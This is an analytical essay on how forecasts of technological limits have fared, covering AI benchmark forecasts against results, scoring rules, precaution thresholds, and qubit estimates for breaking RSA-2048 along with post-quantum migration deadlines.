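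*The Year 2000* also lists ten "radical possibilities" as not expected by 2000, "or perhaps ever". Albright's panel scored the book's hundred innovations but not those ten. Forecasts of what will not happen are rarely scored. Published ceilings on life expectancy are an exception, and panels of AI experts sometimes give probabilities that cover both whether an event will happen and whether it won't.

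The other audits include a few negative forecasts. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Heinlein correctly predicted the absence of time travel, which Karnofsky considers too obvious to deserve much credit. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, earned largely by betting against other people's bold predictions. But Luu added Caplan after the futurists on his original list had done badly, because he remembered Caplan as having a good record, so the score can't show how often such bets succeed in general.

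Gracia's data allow a rough estimate of how often a "no" is right when the question is whether research on a biomedical topic will surge. He counted papers by topic in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and checked how often a topic's yearly total tripled within about three years and reached at least 100. Only 1.4% of all topics did so, so a "no" about a random topic would have been right almost 99% of the time. It would have been right about 78% of the time for topics that met his tool's entry conditions, and only 29% of the time for the 120 places on the lists that the tool picked, although Gracia developed the tool already knowing how those topics had turned out. Paper counts measure scientists' attention rather than what a technology can do. Still, how often a "no" was right depended heavily on which topics it was about, and people seldom state limits on technologies that show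 no sign of progress.

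## Forecasts of AI capabilities checked against results

The best-known early forecast about AI was far too optimistic. In a 1960 essay, usually cited from a 1965 book, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) notes that Simon also listed jobs in which people would keep a relative advantage, including operating earth-moving equipment and some services that depend on meeting face to face. This qualifies his economic forecast, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong by decades. Simon had also said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Others were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought that machines with adult human intelligence were more than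 fifty years away.

### Panels that expected too little

Recent panels have more often erred in the other direction. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests) about threats to humanity and the technologies involved. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. About 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

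Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on three written tests, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). On average, the superforecasters had given the four outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

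All four results came from the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The Olympiad question also has a selection effect like the one in Wu and colleagues' audit, since it could be settled this soon only because the event came early. The tournament's questions about when more advanced AI will arrive remain open, so any overly optimistic forecasts among them can't yet be counted as errors. The three written tests are better evidence because forecasters had to predict a score, and the actual score could have been higher or lower than predicted.

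The panel was too optimistic about climate technology. It expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Caution alone therefore does not explain why the panel's AI forecasts were too low, since it would have made the climate forecasts too low as well.

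Two crude rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters on the 38 questions settled so far. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits both rules. But assuming no change works badly for AI test scores, and the overall result gives no reason to trust that rule there.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier forecasting experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the true scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", meaning they had thought scores that high very unlikely. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site,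 were the best calibrated. The superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, made the largest errors.

Metaculus also provides a counterexample to any general rule that people expect too little of AI. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy checked where every result in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress fell within the range the crowd had predicted. The results were spread about evenly across those ranges. If the crowd had usually been too pessimistic, the results would have bunched towards the fast end. A statistical test found no evidence of bias in either direction.

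### A 2030 forecast that failed within weeks

The most striking miss was in programming. LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from international programming contests, and when it appeared in 2025, the best model solved none of the hard ones without outside tools. That winter the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel on AI about the hard problems. The panel had over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

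The panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Later problem sets may produce lower scores, but under the question's rules the final answer can't be below 33%.

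A reader's comment under the article makes the result look less dramatic. The hard set had only 15 problems. When the question was written, the top four models had solved one each and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), adding two to the three already solved. The forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right by luck about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher. Luck could therefore explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

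The panel also disagreed a good deal. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, far above the median, so anyone who had taken the median as a ceiling would have ignored their forecasts.

### One-year forecasts

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

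| Test | What it involves | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

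The forecasters were almost exactly right on the first two tests, too low on the next two and too high on the last. They missed by 20 points on Cybench, and Epoch AI suggests that many of them did not extend the existing trend. Some also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skill.

Flaws in the test may partly explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted this, because separate analyses suggested that 5 to 10% of the problems contained errors. But in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, from the test's total of 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A score of 81% may therefore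 have been close to the highest a capable model could get without having seen the answers.

The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion. With the correct one of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, still far too low. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

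The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, although a randomized trial of novices in a laboratory found no clear benefit from models of that period. The rating is the company's judgement of what its models might enable, so the forecasters had to predict that judgement as well as the capability.

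Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who thought it would take longer, and the second group's small lead was not statistically significant. Accurately forecasting next year's test scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3

In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI added a harder section, Tier 4, to its FrontierMath benchmark, with problems at the level of mathematical research. The best score at launch was about 5%. The table lists scores since then. The GPT-5 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.4 Pro score comes from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last two rows use OpenAI's own figures, which the AI software company Vellum reprints.

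| Date | Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

GPT-6 Astra missed only about one problem in 40. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), it then solved the only problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models.

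The first and last rows are not strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and before then correct answers to faulty problems may have been marked wrong. If, as an extreme case, 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had a wrong answer on file, a perfect model would have scored only 58%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been equivalent to about 66% on an error-free test. The true effect was probably smaller, but some of the apparent jump in the first half of 2026 could come from the correction.

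Epoch AI's results suggest that OpenAI's models were not trained on the FrontierMath problems available to the company. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used for these earlier tests, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is the reverse of what training on the problems would produce.

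Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an AI system has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

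Many reports instead gave Astra's score as 99.9%, the figure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

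The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also acknowledges that its first report compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise.

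In July, OpenAI had already shown how much the set-up could matter. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its history compressed. OpenAI has an interest in a set-up that raises its models' scores, but the example shows that a very low score can result from how a test is run. Someone who concluded from the spring scores that language models cannot learn new games would have been generalizing from models that kept losing their own reasoning.

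The scores of 0.50% and 62.7% were measured with the same harness, so differences between harnesses can't explain the rise. Companies may have trained their models on similar games once the test was public, which would raise scores without improving other abilities as much.

### Leaps or a fast trend?

On both tests, AI models went from solving almost nothing to solving well over half or nearly all of the problems within about a year. The combined scores in Epoch's Capabilities Index rose much more smoothly. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

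The pace changed once. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. An update in September 2026, before Astra, puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. A forecast that extended the older rate of about 8 points a year from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, which equals the gap between GPT-5 and Astra.

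Since that change, progress has been fast but steady. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra took almost 13 months. At the trend rate of 14 to 15 points a year, it would have taken about 14 or 15 months, so Astra was only one or two months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts required a jump of ten years' progress to count as a discontinuity.

A steady rise in capability can still make the score on a single test jump. The odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) tend to change steadily. They might, for example, improve 20-fold every six months.

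| Month | Odds of solving a problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1 to 7,600 | 0.01% |
| −6 | 1 to 380 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 6 | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| 12 | 400 to 19 | 95% |
| 18 | 8,000 to 19 | 99.8% |

The odds improve 20-fold from each row to the next, but almost all of the visible gain comes in the middle year. On a test with 48 problems, a model would probably score zero in both of the first two rows. Anyone watching the scores would see no progress for those six months and might reasonably conclude that models had reached a limit. Eighteen months later, models would solve nearly all the problems.

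The FrontierMath scores fit a curve of this kind fairly well. A curve through 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026 gives about 18% for October 2025, when the real score was 13%, and 90% for June 2026, when it was 87.8%. It gives 60 to 70% for early 2026, much more than GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, but that score comes from the uncorrected test. A curve drawn through a few points after the event proves little about what was predictable, but it does show that the rise didn't require a sudden breakthrough.

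A pass mark exaggerates the effect further, as the range needed to cross the Atlantic did for aircraft. At the 2025 Olympiad, both companies' systems solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the mark for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* adds that Google's systems had scored 28 the year before, and that prediction markets had still rated gold unlikely in 2025. Google's gain of seven points is equivalent to one more problem. If the gold mark had been one point higher, the superforecasters' 2.3% would have looked sensible for at least another year.

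The score alone understates the change, though. Google's 2024 entry was more specialized and took longer than the contest allows, while the 2025 systems used more general methods. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, warned that the starting point was already high and that some results would cause excitement but reveal little new.

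### High scores and general competence

A saturated test shows that a model can do almost everything on that test, but most jobs provide less clear feedback than tests do. FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, and an ARC-AGI-3 game shows a player when a level is complete. Epoch AI similarly notes that RE-Bench tasks have quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Companies also work hard to score well on popular tests, and some employ people specifically to raise their scores on SWE-bench Verified.

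Astra's other results are uneven. Vellum lists a score of 63.9% for Astra on a set of database migration tasks, up from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On an index of coding agents, Astra scored 67.0, slightly behind two Claude models that it had beaten by almost ten points on Tier 4, so a forecast based only on the mathematics results would have ranked them incorrectly on coding.

Progress on tests also doesn't establish how much people will gain from it. For example, AI has increased the amount of code programmers produce far more than the amount of software they finish. Epoch AI cites podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful as fast as people with long timelines predict. The survey results mostly supported him, but revenue, which reflects how much customers will pay to use the models, grew faster than even these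 optimistic respondents expected.

### Progress that came too slowly

Some forecasts have moved later even as test scores rose. In August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was April 2027. Eleven months later, in July 2026, it was August 2028, a delay of sixteen months, so the expected date was further away than before. The question requires one system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a conversation test and an old Atari game, so its date can depend on details that have little to do with general progress. The shift also shows only that forecasters changed their minds, and the July forecast came before GPT-6 Astra.

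*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicted how quickly AI would improve. In the scenario, AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, and progress then accelerates sharply. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that real progress had been slower than the scenario. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has also said that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, advanced more slowly than he expected.

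Zuckerberg's remark is hard to weigh without a record of what he had expected. The *AI 2027* result is firmer evidence, but the scenario was one of the fastest published in such detail, and progress could fall well short of it and still be faster than the experts on the institute's panel expected. Some forecasts from the same period were too high and others too low, depending largely on who made them and what they were about.

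### What LeCun and Marcus are claiming

Two of the best-known critics of current AI maintain their objections. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

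LeCun's claim is a method limit with no date. It could be true even if a different kind of system reached human-level intelligence next year. It could also be true if language models did many things that people now think they can't, as long as they stopped short of human-level intelligence. The scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't refute it, although they do count against narrower claims that such models can't reason through unfamiliar problems. The claim is becoming harder to test because companies now combine language models with memory, tools and other software. If one of these systems reached human level, people would argue about whether it still counted as a language model.

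Marcus claims that AGI had not arrived by September 2026. Whether he is right depends mainly on what the term means. If AGI means matching people in all areas, Astra's uneven results support him. A high score on one test can't settle the question, even if the test has "AGI" in its name. His claim is about the present and puts no limit on what a successor to Astra will do in 2027.

The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Because the question has a deadline, the limit these forecasts set can be checked. The two groups gave similar odds to Olympiad gold, but this outcome depends on Bostrom's opinion as well as on AI capabilities.

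## What a wrong limit costs, and how to state a useful one

People need to know how sure a forecaster was about a limit to judge how wrong the forecast was. Deciding how to act on the forecast is a separate matter, because it can be sensible to prepare for something unlikely.

### Why "impossible" is a risky forecast

The logarithmic score grades a forecast only by the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

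| Stated probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0% | Infinite | 0 |

Under this score, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Changing a forecast from 10% to 1% lowers the penalty by about 0.1 if the event doesn't happen and raises it by 2.3 if it does, so the change improves the average score only for events that happen less than about 4% of the time. Going from 1% to zero lowers the penalty by another 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and makes it infinite if it does. For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% earned a penalty of 3.8, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% earned 2.5. Both groups can make up for those penalties over many questions, but a forecaster can't make up for an infinite one.

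Other scores penalize a wrong "impossible" less. The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so if the event happens, a forecast of "impossible" gets a penalty of 1 and a forecast of 10% gets 0.81. The logarithmic score is a better guide when a mistake can't be undone. It corresponds to a gambler spreading all her money across the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities she gives them. If she puts nothing on the outcome that happens, she has no money left for the next bet.

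Refusing to set any limits also scores badly. Suppose a list contains 100 capabilities, and one of them arrives within five years. A forecaster who gave each a 1% chance has a total penalty of 5.6, while one who gave each a 50% chance has a penalty of 69. The second forecast also doesn't help anyone decide what to spend money on. If a government thought code-breaking quantum computers and time machines were equally likely by 2035, it would have no more reason to replace its encryption than to prepare for time travel.

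### When a small chance is enough to act on

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. Someone who takes it pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't take it loses L with probability p, which is an average loss of p × L. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 50, the threshold is 2%. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, which would make the average loss 5, five times the cost of the precaution. This supports Rabi's objection to the word "remote". Ord's advice not to bet our lives on an expert's dismissal follows from the same formula, because a very large L makes the threshold very low.

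L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If it would prevent half of the 50, the threshold rises to 4%. The formula also shows how precise a forecast needs to be. With a threshold of 2%, two experts who put the chance at 10% and 40% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates justify the precaution. They would need to settle it if their estimates were 1% and 3%, because only the second is above the threshold.

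Critics object that this rule can justify guarding against any imagined danger. If the imagined loss is a billion, a precaution costing 1 is worthwhile at any probability above one in a billion, and anyone who wants more money can claim a larger loss.

One reply is that the probability and the size of the loss both need an argument behind them. Szilard had a physical reason to expect neutrons from fission, and someone who merely imagines a catastrophe has no comparable reason. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion danger from one a hundred times less likely, so at that level multiplying probability by loss gives no usable answer. Precautions also compete for the same money. Spending 1 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 50 prevents an average loss of 5. Spending 1 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million prevents an average loss of 1, even if both numbers are right.

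This reply works better for invented dangers than for serious ones. If there is a good argument for a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous disaster, following the rule still means spending a great deal to guard against something that will almost certainly not happen. People who find that unacceptable have to say which numbers they reject or explain why average losses are the wrong thing to compare.

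### Encryption and a machine that nobody has built

Quantum computers pose this problem for anyone who keeps secrets. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. In RSA-2048, that number has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal ones. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a reasonable time, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found one that would work on a large quantum computer.

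*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method by factoring 77. The method multiplies 18 by itself repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 at each step. The remainders run 18, 16, 57 and so on, and first reach 1 at the 30th power. Halfway there, at the 15th power, the remainder is 43. The number below it, 42, shares the factor 7 with 77, and the number above it, 44, shares the factor 11, so 77 is 7 × 11. For a 617-digit number, finding the power at which the remainders first reach 1 is hopeless on an ordinary computer, so that step needs a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can do the other steps quickly.

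An attacker can prepare to use such a machine before it exists. Two computers starting a private exchange first agree on a secret key, often by RSA or another method that Shor's algorithm would break. An eavesdropper can record the whole exchange and work out the key years later. Better encryption introduced in the meantime won't protect the recorded copy. But an attacker can't forge a digital signature, which proves who sent a message or wrote a program, until the machine is running.

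Managers therefore have to consider how long their data must stay secret as well as when the machine might arrive. Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days* describes a roadmap for comparing both with the time they need to change their systems. Suppose a hospital finishes replacing its encryption at the end of 2030, and its records must stay secret for 15 years. An eavesdropper could copy records on the last day under the old system, and those records would have to stay secret until the end of 2045. A limit of "no such machine by 2030" is too short for the hospital, which needs one that holds until the end of 2045.

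### How many qubits it would take

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make errors so often that engineers must combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that factoring one such integer in that time would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid of qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations and a round of error correction every millionth of a second.

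*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) kept those assumptions and reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Part of the saving came from breaking an older limit. Researchers had widely assumed that factoring a 2,048-digit binary number required at least 2,048 logical qubits, because the computer had to hold remainders of that length. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to do the arithmetic approximately, in small pieces. Gidney's version of their method needs 1,409 logical qubits. Each uses 430 physical qubits in storage, or 1,352 during computation. With the space for the calculation itself, the total is 897,864 physical qubits.

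Gidney then stated a limit of his own. He saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten "without changing the physical assumptions". Nine months later, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, got the number below 100,000 by changing one of those assumptions. They kept his error rate and speed but allowed connections between qubits that aren't next to each other, which lets engineers pack many logical qubits into one block. Gidney's limit was still true, but it no longer showed how large the machine had to be. Because he had named the condition, readers could see at once why the number had fallen. Chip-making experts in 1977 had hidden similar conditions inside a formula.

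Two other teams have since assumed different kinds of hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes qubits made from atoms that lasers hold and move around. It estimates that 11,000 to 14,000 of these qubits could break RSA-2048 but would take years, while about 102,000 could do it in 97 days. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, assume "cat qubits", circuits designed to make one of the two main types of error extremely rare.

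| Date | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubits × days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Flat grid | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| May 2025 | Flat grid | 0.9 million | 5 days | 4.5 million |
| February 2026 | Longer connections | Under 100,000 | About a month | About 3 million |
| March 2026 | Movable atoms | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 million |

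The last column shows that the fall in qubits from 2019 to 2025 came mostly from letting the computation run longer. The machine became 22 times smaller, but the total work its qubits do fell by only a third. This still helps an attacker, who can wait a week for an old secret but can't build a machine with 20 million qubits.

The cat-qubit estimate is the only one in the table that greatly reduces the total work, and it also assumes the most about future hardware. Each qubit would have to go about 100 years without a bit-flip, the rarer type of error. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports that Alice & Bob's researchers have reached 44 minutes, about 1.2 million times shorter. If the qubits averaged one hour between bit-flips, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that extra error correction would raise the total to about 45,000 qubits. Their paper has not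 yet been peer reviewed, and their company builds cat qubits, so the company benefits from a low estimate.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different kind of encryption, points out that estimates can fall a long way if researchers assume more about future hardware. So a drop from 20 million qubits to 23,000 doesn't mean the machine is nearly 900 times closer, because some of the difficulty has moved from making many qubits to making much better ones.

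Either would be hard. Cain and colleagues say today's most advanced processors have a few hundred physical qubits at most. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms that could serve as qubits, but have not yet computed with an array that large. Many designs must also run close to absolute zero. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026) calculates that Gidney's machine would fill about 90 refrigerators, each holding 10,000 qubits. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that IBM aims to build a machine with 100,000 qubits by 2033. That would match the estimate by Webster and colleagues if the qubits were accurate enough and had the right connections.

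### Deadlines set before the machine exists

Governments are already preparing for quantum computers that could break current encryption. On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers (Federal Register, 2026). Federal agencies must use these methods to establish keys on their most important systems by 31 December 2030, and for digital signatures on those systems by 31 December 2031. The previous target, set in 2022, was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). The order leaves national security systems to a separate process. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that a European Union roadmap also gives operators of critical infrastructure until 2030.

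Gidney had already supported similar dates from a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would discourage vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. He didn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." He wanted people to prepare anyway, because a wrong guess would expose years of stored secrets.

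The schedule still depends on hardware limits. If officials expected a code-breaking machine next spring, they would have to stop using RSA at once and accept that many systems would fail. Instead, agencies have four and a half years to replace it for key establishment. *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reports that agencies must work in phases and submit a plan to the White House budget office. The order doesn't explain why signatures get an extra year, but the difference makes sense because only key exchanges are already at risk.

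Assessing the risk requires a guess about the date, because it depends on the probability that the machine will exist by a given year, such as 2045. The C/L rule only means that a rough guess may be good enough. Some security companies want to skip forecasting. Michael Murphy of Arqit, which sells quantum-safe encryption, told Computer Weekly that advances "will come in large steps that are unpredictable", and that people should assess the risk instead of guessing the date. The estimates since 2019 support him on the large steps.

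The decision to move the American deadline earlier than 2035 was also separate from the decision to replace the encryption. For the earlier deadline, C is the extra cost of hurrying, and L is the damage if someone eventually reads what agencies would have sent under the old system in the meantime. Agencies can reduce C by starting with the systems that hold information that must stay secret longest.

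Hurrying to adopt new standards also carries risks. According to Techzine, two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. An organization that had rushed to rely on SIKE alone would have been less safe than before. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore recommend hybrid schemes during the changeover. These combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

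Some assets cannot be protected in advance. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoin behind an early type of lock that leaves the public key exposed. Many owners have lost their keys or abandoned their coins, and nobody else can move those coins to safety.

### A limit that people can use

The claim "Quantum computers won't break encryption for decades" is almost useless to a planner because it includes no test, date or probability. If the estimates fall again, the speaker can say that nothing important has changed. A useful version has five parts.

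| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability and test | Someone publicly factors the RSA-2048 challenge number, a published test case, on a quantum computer |
| Date | By 31 December 2030 |
| Probability | 3% |
| Assumption | The job still takes at least 10,000 physical qubits |
| Observation that would withdraw it | A quantum computer solves FFDLP-512, or a credible design needs fewer than 5,000 qubits |

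The 3% only illustrates the form, and a real forecaster would have to defend the number. The decision also depends on what the precaution costs and how large the loss would be. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 2%, so someone who is 97% sure that the limit will hold should still take it.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller code-breaking problem, FFDLP-512, as a milestone. Ordinary computers can already solve it, but a quantum computer would need every component required to break RSA-2048. The researchers estimate that a quantum computer could solve it in 21 minutes with 6,656 cat qubits. Doing so would therefore be much better evidence of progress than factoring a small number with shortcuts.

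The milestone would still be a late warning. If the largest machines doubled in size every year, they would grow from 6,656 qubits to 22,593 in about 21 months, while American agencies have four and a half years to replace their key-establishment methods. The milestone would justify changing a forecast, but an organization that needs five years' notice should choose an earlier sign, such as an error-corrected calculation on 1,000 qubits.

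The word "publicly" makes the claim easy to check but leaves out any machine an intelligence agency keeps secret. Published estimates may also start to lag behind what researchers know. Babbush and colleagues withheld the details of their improved attack and published a mathematical proof that they had it, because they think researchers should now stop publishing such instructions. A planner should therefore use a higher probability than the public test suggests. The hospital whose records must stay secret until the end of 2045 also needs a second claim with that date, and the probability of that claim should be higher still.
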